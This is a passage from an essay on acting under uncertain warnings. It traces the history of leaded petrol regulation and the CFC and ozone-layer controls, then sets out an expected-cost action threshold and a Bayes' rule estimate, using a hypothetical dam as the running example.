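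The US Bureau of Mines had been studying that question by exposing animals to exhaust. General Motors paid for the work. By the summer of 1924, the contract gave its partner, the new Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, the right to approve the results before publication. The bureau released its preliminary findings the day after the fifth refinery worker died and called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on industrial lead poisoning, was among the critics who objected that the bureau had ventilated the cages too well for dust to collect.

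### The Surgeon General's conference

On 20 May 1925, Cumming brought company officials, doctors and trade unionists together in Washington. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) record what they said almost word for word. Cumming began by telling them that no federal law would let him restrict the product, whatever they found. The Ethyl Corporation had already stopped selling it two weeks earlier. (Rosner and Markowitz place the announcement at the end of the conference, but speakers on the day took it for granted that sales had stopped.)

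Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, estimated how much lead people would inhale from exhaust gas, using its make-up and the carbon monoxide levels he and a colleague had measured in New York's streets. Someone who spent ten hours a day in heavy traffic would breathe in about half a milligram, or less if some of the lead stuck in the silencer. An earlier expert had estimated that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Henderson told the conference that to anyone who studied industrial disease, "the daily inhalation of half a milligram of lead is a serious matter". He also thought that doctors would miss the early signs. In Danbury, Connecticut, he had seen hatters whose hands shook too badly to lift a glass of water, yet ordinary physicians hadn't recognised the mercury poisoning.

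Hamilton worried most about controlling exposure to lead. She knew of no lead trade, however well run, that was entirely free of poisoning, and factories at least had managers and doctors. "But how are you going to control the whole country?" she asked. She urged chemists to find another additive, and reminded them that Britain had done something similar during a war. By 1917, British chemists had replaced a varnish for fighter planes that had killed 12 workers.

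Robert Kehoe, a young physiologist from Cincinnati who worked for the companies, presented most of the evidence on people. He had compared men who handled leaded petrol with men from Columbus, Ohio, where he said nobody had ever sold it. Both groups had similar amounts of lead in their urine and stools, so he concluded that those amounts did not matter. David Edsall, a dean at Harvard, thought something must have gone wrong, because careful studies had rarely found lead in people who hadn't been exposed to it. Kehoe's animal experiment had also gone wrong, because he had kept the guinea pigs in a room used to store old cans of the additive, and the untreated animals had taken in as much lead as the treated ones. Henderson thought this showed what would happen in garages.

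Kehoe admitted that his data on people were inconclusive, but argued that something so useful should not be "thrown into the discard on the basis of opinions". He said the company would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone could show "an actual danger to the public". Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Corporation, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that might one day make a gallon go 50% further. He said it would be a blunder to give it up "merely because of our fears".

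This was a respectable case, given the evidence available at the time. Motorists had used leaded petrol for more than two years, and health officers in Detroit and several Ohio cities had found no illness among filling-station workers. Listeners did not know that Emery Hayhurst, who presented the Ohio results, was also a consultant to the Ethyl Corporation. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, replied that the absence of reported cases meant little when so few of the exposed men had been properly examined. Joseph Aub, another Harvard doctor, calculated that if all American petrol contained the additive, cars would release 50,000 tons of lead a year. He wanted proof that this was harmless before sales resumed, a position later known as the strong precautionary principle.

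Two health officials proposed keeping leaded petrol off the market until a committee had reported. Howard objected "most strenuously", and the conference compromised. It asked Cumming to appoint seven experts, called for the whole investigation to be publicly funded, and endorsed the company's own decision to suspend sales "temporarily".

### The Kehoe rule

The committee had about seven months. It had 252 men from Dayton and Cincinnati examined. Of these, 134 were drivers or garage workers who used leaded petrol, 57 did similar jobs but did not use it, and 61 worked in factories with heavy lead dust. In January 1926, the committee reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its use. But it warned that longer exposure might lead to chronic disease in susceptible people, and that wider use might create conditions it had not studied. It urged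 the government to keep investigating and Congress to provide the money.

Sales resumed that June, and the government did not continue the research. Kehoe argued that the industry should pay for further work, since there was no sign of immediate danger, and the Public Health Service agreed. He later ran a laboratory that the lead industry had built for him at the University of Cincinnati, and was also the Ethyl Corporation's medical director. The university contributed one dollar a year to his salary. In 1966, he told a Senate committee that his laboratory had done most of the research on lead in the general population, and that the makers and distributors of lead additives had paid for it.

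Alan Loeb, who has written about the history of the conference, uses the name "Kehoe rule" for the promise to stop selling leaded petrol once somebody had shown that it was harmful. Nriagu (1998) explains in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* that the rule suited the company whether or not lead in petrol was harmful. Even if it was, the company could go on selling leaded petrol until somebody proved the harm, which could take decades with a slow poison.

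It can be reasonable to demand facts, and the US Supreme Court later made a similar demand of OSHA over benzene. But under that ruling, OSHA could still keep testing workers for harm. With lead in petrol, the critics had to prove the harm while the companies decided which studies to fund, so waiting for evidence could easily have meant waiting indefinitely.

This doesn't mean Kehoe was dishonest. He ran long experiments in which volunteers ate or breathed measured doses of lead, and he concluded that the body could get rid of as much as it took in. He thought that lead was a natural part of the human body and did no harm below about 80 micrograms per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood. But he was looking for illness that a doctor could detect in an examination. Since almost nobody outside the industry was doing similar work, hardly anyone could ask again why the men from Columbus had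 so much lead in them.

### Patterson's comparison

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was trying to work out the age of the Earth from the slow decay of uranium into lead. His samples kept picking up lead from the air, clothes and even his own hair, so he developed a very strict method for keeping it out. He came to suspect that earlier scientists had mistaken contamination for the natural level of lead.

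In 1965, Patterson compared the lead in modern Americans with the amount they would have carried in a world without lead smelters and leaded petrol, which he estimated from the chemistry of the Earth's crust. Typical levels in their blood and bodies were at least 100 times his estimates of the natural levels. City air contained more than 1 microgram of lead per cubic metre, about 2,000 times his natural estimate of 0.0005. Kehoe had found lead in everyone and concluded that it was normal, but similar levels would also be found if everyone were contaminated, so his finding did not show that those levels were safe.

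Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper before publication. He thought Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended printing the paper so that others could demolish its conclusions. Instead, as Kovarik describes, studies of Arctic ice and deep-sea mud confirmed that far more lead had settled in recent times than before the industrial revolution.

Patterson had removed the main reason for thinking that a lead level 100 times the natural one was safe, but he had not shown that anyone was ill. He suspected that lead did harm well below Kehoe's threshold, though this level might still have been harmless. A regulator who wanted proof of harm would have had to keep waiting.

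### The Ethyl ruling

In 1973, before the evidence of harm was clear, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol from an average of 2.2 grams per gallon to 1.7 grams in 1975 and 0.5 grams by 1979. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009), Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, who drafted the rule, stress the part that independent scientists played in it.

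The Ethyl Corporation and other manufacturers sued to overturn the EPA's rule. The Clean Air Act let the EPA regulate a fuel additive if its exhaust emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare", and the manufacturers argued that this required proof of actual harm. A panel of judges at first ruled for them. The full D.C. Circuit then threw out that decision, reheard the case and upheld the rule in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

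The D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that endangering people is different from harming them, since someone can be in danger and come out unhurt. It noted that Congress had removed a stricter requirement for factual findings from the law, and gave weight to the agency's own reading of the law. The EPA could therefore assess a risk and, if it was significant, act before anyone could prove injury. Regulation under such a law, the court wrote, "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". The majority also accepted that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a small chance of a grave harm can count as much as a large chance of a mild one.

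The ruling still required the risk to be significant and the agency to explain its judgement. But it gave the agency more room to act on early warnings than the benzene ruling did four years later under a different law. The engineer's warning fails the benzene test on a literal reading, but it would have a much stronger case under the Ethyl reasoning because a burst dam is among the most severe local hazards. Many judges were uncomfortable with that reasoning. The vote was close, and the Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* describes deep differences between the two sides over how courts should review such predictions.

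Catalytic converters, as well as precaution, pushed the United States towards unleaded petrol. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90% cut in several other pollutants from cars, and General Motors, which had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962, wanted to meet the target with catalytic converters. Lead ruins the platinum in these converters, so from the mid-1970s new American cars needed unleaded petrol regardless of lead's effects on people. It is hard to say how quickly health concerns alone would have brought about the change.

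### Children's teeth and blood

The best evidence on children came after the EPA had issued its rule. A blood test mostly shows recent exposure, but teeth store lead for years. The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues therefore collected teeth from about 2,500 primary school children and compared the lead in them with the children's school performance. They allowed for family circumstances and other differences that might have explained the results. The more lead a child's teeth contained, the worse the child did on every measure. A doctor examining a single child would have missed most of these effects. In 1982, a scientist who worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating the data, but an EPA advisory panel eventually dismissed the charge, and researchers in other countries found similar results.

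Lead levels in children's blood fell sharply as lead was removed from petrol. In the mid-1970s, the average American child under six had 16.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. By 1996, after the amount of lead in petrol had fallen by more than 98%, the average was 3.6. Some of the drop must have come from other changes, such as less lead in paint and food cans. But other countries saw similar declines when they removed lead from petrol, and *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*, a study from New Zealand, concludes that its removal was probably the main cause of the decline in recent times.

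Kehoe told the Senate in 1966 that he knew of no poisoned children with lead levels below about 80 micrograms. Doctors later lowered the level that counted as lead poisoning in a child, from 40 micrograms in 1972 to 25 in 1985 and 15 in 1990. By the 1990 standard, the average small child of the mid-1970s had lead poisoning.

The rest of the world took much longer to stop using leaded petrol. In 1996, the World Bank estimated that savings in health care would be more than ten times the cost of switching to other additives. Algeria, the last country where filling stations sold leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 98 years after the first sale. A systematic review, *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, concludes that the additive caused reduced intelligence and disordered behaviour in millions of children, and early deaths from heart and kidney disease among adults.

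### When precaution forbids every option

Leaded petrol shows how much damage a missed hazard can do, but it is less clear that the strong precautionary principle would have prevented that damage. If nobody may sell a fuel until it is proved safe, the rule also applies to any substitute. The obvious substitute in 1925 was benzol, which is mostly benzene. Howard told the conference that benzol blends, mostly containing 40% to 50% benzol, had made up 70% of the motor fuel sold in Baltimore in 1923. He said that benzol was a cumulative poison too. When he asked whether the city had seen any sign of chronic poisoning, its health department's representative answered, "We have not investigated it."

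A strict rule would have taken both leaded and ordinary petrol off the market. Engineers expected oil to run short within decades, and Howard could have argued that wasting it by burning ordinary petrol was also a serious threat. Sunstein's objection applies here, because a principle that forbids every option is no help in choosing one.

The United States later had this trouble with a replacement for lead. In the 1980s and 1990s, refiners turned to an additive called MTBE, which also reduced smog. McGarity (2019) recounts in *MTBE* that by the end of the 1990s the additive had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the country. This is a weak argument for having kept lead in petrol, because McGarity describes five points at which the EPA or Congress could have prevented the crisis or made it much smaller. The replacement needed the same scrutiny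 as the original.

Most defenders of precaution reply that a measure should be in proportion to the danger and to the evidence for it. On this view, an official compares leaded petrol with benzol, alcohol and plain petrol, rather than judging the safety of each separately, and gives extra weight to harm that is widespread or hard to reverse. Leaded petrol does badly in this comparison because lead never breaks down and nobody can avoid breathing the air in the street. While the evidence is thin, the official also prefers measures that are easy to lift, such as a temporary halt to sales.

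Requiring proportionate action keeps the precautionary principle from contradicting itself, but also makes it much less of a rule. "Reasonable grounds" and "proportionate" are matters of judgement, and the European Environment Agency itself says that choosing between precautionary measures must remain an essentially political business. An official who already favours a policy will find the grounds for it reasonable. The principle is also least helpful when a warning is hard to understand. In 1925, the critics were well-known professors and everyone in the room agreed that lead was a poison, so the dispute was mainly over dose. But a director who can't follow the seepage model, and has nobody to explain it, can't tell whether it gives reasonable grounds for concern.

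### What the 1925 conference could have done

It would be unfair to blame the people in Washington for not knowing what Needleman found fifty years later. Small amounts of lead were difficult to measure. Edsall was sure there was a hazard but said he couldn't tell how severe it was. A permanent ban on leaded gasoline, based on the evidence available then, would have been hard to defend to anyone who took the promised fuel savings seriously.

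A longer halt was much easier to defend. The conference couldn't impose one, but states and cities could, and several already had. The motion that the conference watered down would have kept leaded petrol out of ordinary filling stations until the committee reported. Its supporters said it would still allow supplies to test garages, and Henderson thought it would not apply to aircraft. These exceptions would have met one doctor's objection that nobody can study the effects of a product that nobody uses.

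The conference could also have asked for measurements of the lead in street air. Henderson had given it a figure to check. The committee relied instead on an engine test by the Ethyl Corporation, from which one member estimated 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre, a figure he called "very tentative". Independent scientists didn't measure the lead in street air until the 1960s. They found far more than he had estimated, though by then there was also far more traffic.

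The committee could also have looked at the alternatives. According to a newspaper report that Kovarik cites, the organisers had planned to hear from people who claimed to have safer additives, but decided at the last minute that this was outside the conference's scope. Company officials suggested that there was no good substitute. Four months later, Howard wrote privately that benzol blends were "equal or superior" to leaded petrol at preventing knock, and General Motors' own researchers had long known that alcohol worked as well. Benzol had its own dangers, but a committee free to compare the options might have taken alcohol seriously.

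The worst decision was probably to let leaded petrol back on sale without continuing the committee's study. In January 1926, the committee had reported what its small study might have missed and what the government should do about it. Continuing the study with public money would not have required a ban, or even agreement that leaded petrol was dangerous. Keeping leaded petrol off sale for longer would have had drawbacks, but perhaps not serious ones, since Americans went on driving between May 1925 and June 1926, when they had none to buy.

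## The case for starting small and tightening later

People who favour starting small think an institution needn't decide whether a warning is true before acting on it. In their view, it should take cheap steps that it can easily undo, pay to gather the missing evidence, and set out in advance how it will strengthen or drop the measures. The 1925 conference could have done this with leaded petrol. The dam's director would lower the water only a little for now, and would agree on gauge readings for both emptying and refilling the reservoir.

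The protection of the ozone layer is the best case for starting small. In 1974, two chemists warned of a harm that nobody had observed. The United States began by restricting the chemicals responsible in spray cans, and a 1987 treaty eventually ended almost all production of them.

### The chlorine cycle

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of the usual two. It is thinly spread through the stratosphere, between about 10 and 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They don't burn, aren't poisonous and react with almost nothing, so manufacturers put them in refrigerators and spray cans. By 1972, the world was making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main types.

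Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know what became of all this gas. They could find nothing near the ground that removed it. CFCs hardly dissolve in rain, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere doesn't break them up. They therefore drift upwards, and above about 20 kilometres the following happens:

1. Strong ultraviolet light splits a chlorine atom off the CFC molecule.
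2. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen behind: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
3. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a loose oxygen atom. The two oxygen atoms pair up and the chlorine goes free: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom can then react with another ozone molecule. According to *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*, an article from the period in the magazine Resources, one atom can destroy about 10,000 ozone molecules. Sometimes the chlorine takes a hydrogen atom from methane and becomes hydrogen chloride, which does not destroy ozone, but another reaction can release the chlorine again. The damage ends permanently only when the chlorine sinks back to the lower atmosphere and rain washes it out.

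Molina and Rowland also saw that the delay between releasing CFCs and losing ozone would be a problem. CFCs take years to rise into the stratosphere and last for 40 to 150 years, so any observed ozone loss would probably keep getting worse for some time after governments cut emissions. Most of the lead time, the period between a usable warning and the last moment at which action still helps, could pass before anyone could observe a loss.

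The warning was based on laboratory measurements and calculation. By the estimates of the time, past releases had destroyed about 0.5% of the ozone, while natural fluctuations could raise or lower the total by 5%. The early forecasts were rough, and later writers disagree about what they were. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical article, gives a predicted loss of 7% to 13% over a hundred years, while Resources gives the same loss over fifteen years.

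### The Academy's two years

The manufacturers began asking about side effects first. In 1972, DuPont invited other producers to discuss what CFCs might do to plants and animals, and nineteen companies went on to fund at least $20 million of research. But when Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFC spray cans, the industry paid for full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents. This account comes from Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*. They are hardly neutral, since they worked for years on replacing these chemicals, but they credit the companies for the research as well as blaming them for the attacks.

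The industry split in June 1975, when SC Johnson, the fifth-largest American maker of aerosol sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs. That month, Oregon also became the first state to ban them in spray cans. But in July the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected an environmental group's request for a ban because it saw too little evidence of harm, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology of the dispute.

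The National Academy of Sciences published its review in September 1976. Physics Today's *Academy delays decision on fluorocarbon regulation* reported that the Academy's experts thought fluorocarbon releases at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone, and were fairly sure the figure lay between 2% and 20%. This range covered only the errors they knew how to estimate, not important reactions that nobody had thought of. They had just seen how much one reaction could matter. Rowland, Molina and a colleague had found that chlorine nitrate, a compound that temporarily ties up chlorine, was more stable than expected, and including it cut the predicted ozone loss by almost half.

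The Academy's committee advised the government to wait for clearly better data, but for no more than two years, and then to restrict some uses of CFCs if an ozone loss of more than a few per cent still looked like a major possibility. John Tukey, the statistician who chaired the committee, contrasted this with the industry's position, which was to wait two years whatever happened. The committee also made an early attempt to compare the harm from a delay with the value of what could be learned in the meantime. If the world halved its releases in 1979 instead of 1977, the ozone loss at any later date would change by at most a sixth of 1%, with perhaps five more deaths a year after more than a century. Two years of vigorous research might shrink the known uncertainty from tenfold to four- or fivefold.

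Federal agencies started work on a ban anyway. Within about a month, the Food and Drug Administration proposed ending the use of CFCs in hairsprays and deodorants, and the EPA made similar plans for pesticides. In November 1976, the Consumer Product Safety Commission granted the request it had rejected sixteen months earlier, although nobody had measured any ozone loss in the meantime. Writing the rules took time, so the ban on most CFC aerosols came in 1978, around the end of the Academy's two years.

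Spray cans were a good place to begin. Deodorants, hairsprays and other non-essential sprays accounted for over half of the world's CFC releases, while home refrigerators, which matter far more to people's health, accounted for less than 1%. Of the alternatives, hydrocarbon propellants catch fire easily and pumps can't produce such a fine, even spray. But hydrocarbons were cheaper than CFCs, and nearly every American company had already switched by the time of the ban. If Molina and Rowland had been wrong, the companies could have switched back.

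### The falling estimates

Congress kept the research going with a 1977 law that required the EPA and other agencies to study the ozone layer and report every two years (National Research Council, *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction*, 1982). The first results made the danger look greater. In 1979, an Academy panel more than doubled the estimated ozone loss, to 16.5%. However, Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, noted that a British government report said such figures were of doubtful significance.

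The EPA responded in October 1980 with a plan to freeze American production of CFCs at once and cut it substantially when other countries did the same. Robert Rabin, a law professor who had just spent a year at the agency, wrote in *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons* that the chemical industry wanted no action until somebody had measured a significant loss of ozone. He replied that by then the releases might already have passed a tolerable level. Measurements at the time favoured the industry's position. A 1981 manufacturers' review, kept by the United Nations Environment Programme, cites three groups of analysts, one of them at DuPont, who all found that ozone had risen very slightly between 1970 and 1979, by less than the margin of error.

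The estimates then began to fall, mainly because chemists were measuring reaction speeds more accurately. By early 1981, new data had brought the 16.5% down to about 10%. By 1984, the widely accepted figure was 2% to 4%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (1986). Reason reports that the Academy had come to think total ozone might even increase. Rowland complained that the industry "jumped all over those low numbers".

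The low totals for ozone loss could be misleading. In one scenario, Donald Wuebbles of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory calculated a total loss of only 2%, but this combined a 30% loss in the upper stratosphere with a 10% gain lower down, where there is more ozone. A small error in either figure would have changed the total greatly. Few people outside the field worried about this, and the EPA never imposed its freeze. Car air conditioners, plastic foams and electronics factories used more and more CFCs. Nangle (1989), in *Stratospheric Ozone*, reports that world production of the two main types, which had fallen as people gave up CFC sprays, was nearly back at its 1974 peak by 1986.

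These years are awkward for anyone who favours starting small. The United States had taken a cheap first step and was paying for research, but it had no agreed rule for taking the next step. An obvious rule might have made things worse. If the EPA had promised in 1978 to tighten its controls if the Academy's estimate of ozone loss rose above 10% and to relax them if the accepted figure fell below 5%, it would have tightened them in 1979 and relaxed them in 1984, a few months before British scientists reported the largest ozone loss yet seen.

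All the estimates left out reactions on solid particles, and more accurate figures for the gas reactions did not fill that gap. Molina and Rowland had pointed out in 1974 that their calculations covered only reactions between gases, and that almost nothing was known about how chlorine behaved on solid particles.

### How scientists found the hole

The British Antarctic Survey measured ozone from the ground at Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast. In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount overhead each October, in the southern spring, had dropped steeply. In 1983 it had fallen below 200 Dobson units, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone two millimetres thick, for the first time there. Scientists had expected a worldwide loss of about 1% per decade. "We were promised an early warning," Rowland told the Los Angeles Times, "but we didn't expect 45%." *The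 Ozone Layer*, a philosophy of science study of the episode, explains that scientists' models put the greatest damage high above the tropics and could not produce an Antarctic hole.

In 1986, the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon and her colleagues suggested that the missing step took place on the surface of cloud particles in the very cold polar stratosphere. Reactions there turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that destroy ozone when the sun returns.

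The software for NASA's satellite flagged ozone readings below 180 units as unreliable, because nobody had calibrated it for so little ozone, but it kept them. In the popular story, the satellite had recorded the ozone hole years earlier, but the software threw the low readings away and nobody knew until Farman published. Gavin Schmidt (2017) admits in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* that he had told this story himself before checking it.

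NASA's scientists had also noticed the flags. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) give an inside account in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. Processing ran about nine months late, so the team didn't see the October 1983 readings until June 1984. They found the problem within hours, ruled out a fault in the satellite, and then compared its readings with those from the ground station at the South Pole, which showed a normal level of about 300 units. The check was sensible, but the station's figures were wrong because somebody had read the wrong channels on the instrument. New data from the station confirmed the satellite readings in October 1984, and in December the team submitted a summary for a conference the following August, but Farman's paper came out before the conference.

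Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own agency, and Farman told an interviewer that nobody at NASA had been looking at the flagged data. But the conference summary, which Schmidt has published, supports Bhartia and McPeters's version.

Scientists missed other chances to spot the hole. In October 1983, Farman's colleague Jonathan Shanklin wrote to NASA to ask whether satellites could confirm the low readings. The letter went to a centre that worked with balloons and rockets, and there is no record that anyone there told the satellite team. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, presented low readings from another Antarctic station at a conference in 1984, but hardly anyone noticed. An institution that starts small relies on measurements to decide when to do more. Here, three groups had unusual readings and took well over a year to put the results together.

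### A treaty designed for tightening

Governments began negotiating before Farman's paper appeared. At a conference in Vienna in March 1985, the United States hoped to persuade other countries to ban CFC sprays at once. The countries agreed only to do more research, share data and meet again in 1987. This agreement, the Vienna Convention, set no limits on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the European Commission signed on 16 September 1987, did. It required industrial countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century, and to freeze their use of halons, a related group of chemicals found in fire extinguishers.

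It is unclear how much the ozone hole influenced the negotiators. Bhartia and McPeters write that it "arguably" did not directly influence the signing, though it greatly helped the public and policymakers accept the treaty. The timing partly supports them. The negotiators had agreed on the 1987 meeting before they knew about the hole, and when they signed, scientists had not yet ruled out unusual air currents or the solar cycle as its cause. Research flights over Antarctica that season showed that chlorine was the cause, but too late to affect the text. The negotiators also had other reasons to act. CFC production was growing fast, and a NASA draft in early 1986 had put estimated future ozone loss back up to between 4.9% and 9.4%, even if releases stayed at their 1980 level.

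But the same governments had refused to set limits in March 1985, before pictures of the hole appeared in newspapers around the world. Those pictures probably made some difference. The negotiators acted without proof of what had caused the hole, but they were no longer relying on a prediction alone.

Andersen and colleagues call the first controls "meagre", but the EPA projected that they would prevent a great deal of harm. With no controls, the agency expected about 154 million extra cases of the milder skin cancers in the United States by 2075, compared with 3.7 million if countries froze halons and halved CFC production. Nobody can forecast cancers a century ahead with much confidence, but the reason for the large difference is probably sound, because production had been growing and a cap would stop that growth.

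The treaty's members also set up a way to check whether the controls were strict enough. In 1988, UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, organised panels of experts on the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics. Governments couldn't censor their findings. The technology panel included engineers from companies that had promised to give up the chemicals, so these engineers knew which substitutes worked.

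Members could then tighten the treaty by amendment or by adjustment. An amendment adds new chemicals and binds only the countries that ratify it. An adjustment speeds up the timetable for chemicals already on the list and binds every member without further ratification. Between 1990 and 2016, members agreed five amendments and six adjustments. In 1990, they also set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs. Some later controls covered the substitutes themselves, such as the 2016 amendment on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do very little harm to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2017, members had phased out 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the treaty controls. But chlorine lingers, and Andersen and colleagues expect the ozone layer to take until the end of this century to recover.

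### What better instruments would have shown

*The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (Guan, Santer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if scientists had always had today's instruments, they would first have detected the damage to the ozone layer in about 1957, some 28 years before Farman's paper.

The study, led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used simulations. According to MIT News' *Scientists find ozone depletion began decades before discovery of ozone hole*, the team used 16 model runs to work out how much ozone varies naturally, for example after volcanic eruptions. They then added the industrial chemicals that people had released and looked for where the ozone loss first stood out from the natural variation. It first stood out in the upper stratosphere over the tropics, where the loss was small but the natural variation was even smaller.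 The main cause was carbon tetrachloride, a dry-cleaning and degreasing solvent whose traces in polar ice increase from the 1940s. Molina and Rowland had left it out of their 1974 calculations, and the Montreal Protocol did not cover it until 1990.

The instruments needed to detect an ozone loss didn't exist in 1957, so nobody ignored a warning that year. The finding matters more for the argument of 1980, when the industry wanted to wait for a measured loss. If the simulation is right, a loss had existed for more than twenty years by then, and the evidence was missing only because the instruments weren't good enough to detect it. NASA had tried to improve them with a satellite launched in 1978, which could measure ozone at about 40 kilometres, where theory predicted the first losses. Within a year, dirt on its optical surfaces had made it unfit to detect such small changes. It was later useful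 over Antarctica because the loss there was so large.

### Where starting small is harder

People who prefer to wait for evidence can fairly say that ozone was an easy case. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that substitutes made the policy possible. DuPont, which had a quarter of the world market for CFCs, identified the leading alternative in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. In 1987, a team of experts from five countries estimated for the EPA that the substitutes would cost three to five times as much as CFCs. Since CFCs sold for less than $2 a kilogram, the switch would have added little to the price of a refrigerator.

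Some of the substitutes still had to be developed, though. GAO's *Stratospheric Ozone*, a report by the US government's audit office, describes producers still trying to develop practical ones after the treaty was signed. The prospect of controls gave companies a reason to finish the work, and each new substitute made stricter controls easier to accept. A first step can start this process for other hazards, but only if a substitute is possible and somebody can make money from it.

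It also helped that few companies made CFCs. The United States had five producers, and Rabin thought the EPA could enforce a limit mainly by checking their sales records. The countries that signed in Montreal accounted for almost all production, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Regulating a practice common to millions of farmers or small workshops would be much harder.

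Half measures work better against hazards where each reduction prevents some harm. Every tonne of CFCs kept out of the air saved some ozone. Lead is similar, and the EPA's 1973 order reduced it in petrol by stages. Half measures are riskier when there may be no time for a second step. In 1976 the CDC's staff feared that swine flu would cross the country before clinics could respond. A small step can also make people think the problem has been dealt with. The EPA worried in 1980 that large American cuts would lull foreign producers into doing nothing, and newspapers published very little about ozone between the late 1970s and 1985.

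The dam's director could still borrow much from the ozone treaty. Gauges should go in several parts of the dam, not only where the engineer's model predicts a leak, since the models of the stratosphere were right about chlorine but wrong about where the damage would show first. Somebody independent of the dam's owner should read them, and the authority should be able to lower the water further without reopening the argument with the farmers. But the director first needs to know how long the reservoir takes to empty. If that takes three weeks and the dam could fail two days after the first bad reading, the readings will come too late to save the town, and the director has to decide now how far to lower the water.

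## The case for comparing the chance of harm with the cost of acting

If the gauges would warn of a flood too late, the director must decide now whether the chance of one is high enough to justify losing a harvest. The most direct way to decide is to put figures on both and compare them. On this view, an institution needs to estimate how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how much it would cost to prevent. It does not need proof of a hazard or a ruling on what counts as reasonable concern. Leaving the reservoir full is judged the same way, because it has an expected cost too.

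### The threshold

Suppose that acting costs C whatever happens, that the harm would cause a loss L, and that acting would avert a share e of that loss. Let p be the probability of the harm. An institution that does nothing expects to lose pL. One that acts pays C and still expects to lose the part it can't avert, which is p(1 − e)L. Acting is cheaper when

C + p(1 − e)L < pL,

which simplifies to

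p > C/(eL).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of harm above which acting is better than waiting.

Suppose lowering the reservoir for a year costs the farmers $3 million. A flood would cost the town $1 billion, including a sum for the lives lost, and lowering the water would prevent three-quarters of that loss. Lowering the water is then worth the cost if the chance of a flood that year is above 3/(0.75 × 1,000), which is 0.4%, or one in 250.

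The probability and the cost have to cover the same period. A director who gives the engineer's model a three in ten chance of being right puts the chance of failure at 3% within ten years, or about 0.3% a year. The $3 million pays for only one year's protection, so the yearly figure is the right one to compare with the threshold, and it falls just below. Using the ten-year figure would overstate the case for acting tenfold.

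Weather forecasters use a simpler version that assumes acting prevents the whole loss, so the threshold is C/L, the cost of acting divided by the loss. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on AI weather forecasting, credits the model to work from 1952 and 1977 and uses it to judge how much a forecast is worth to different users. A grower who can cover seedlings for a few dollars should act on a small chance of frost, while a city should be fairly confident of a hurricane before it evacuates everybody.

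People who can't put a price on a flood may still be able to judge how much worse one mistake is than another. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) gives the example of a river town. Residents think that failing to forecast a flood over the low causeway is about as bad as a false alarm, so forecasters should warn of one at a probability of 50%. They think a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm when the flood would close the primary school, which lowers the threshold to 25%. The threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. This equals C/L when the cost of a miss is measured against a perfect forecast. As *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) explains, a miss costs only L − C more than a perfect forecast, because someone with a perfect forecast would still have paid C for the precaution.

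### From a warning to a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can be used to estimate p from a warning if there are records of earlier ones. Suppose that 5% of past warnings like the engineer's were right about a weakness in a dam. This is the base rate, where the calculation starts. The director then asks a second specialist to check the model. This specialist has endorsed 80% of past warnings that proved true (the hit rate) and 10% of those that didn't (the false-alarm rate).

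Out of 1,000 warnings, 50 are true and the specialist endorses 40 of them. The other 950 are untrue and the specialist endorses 95. An endorsed warning is therefore true 40 times out of 135, or about 30% of the time, which is one way the director could have arrived at three in ten. With a base rate b, a hit rate h and a false-alarm rate f, the formula is

probability that the warning is true = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f).

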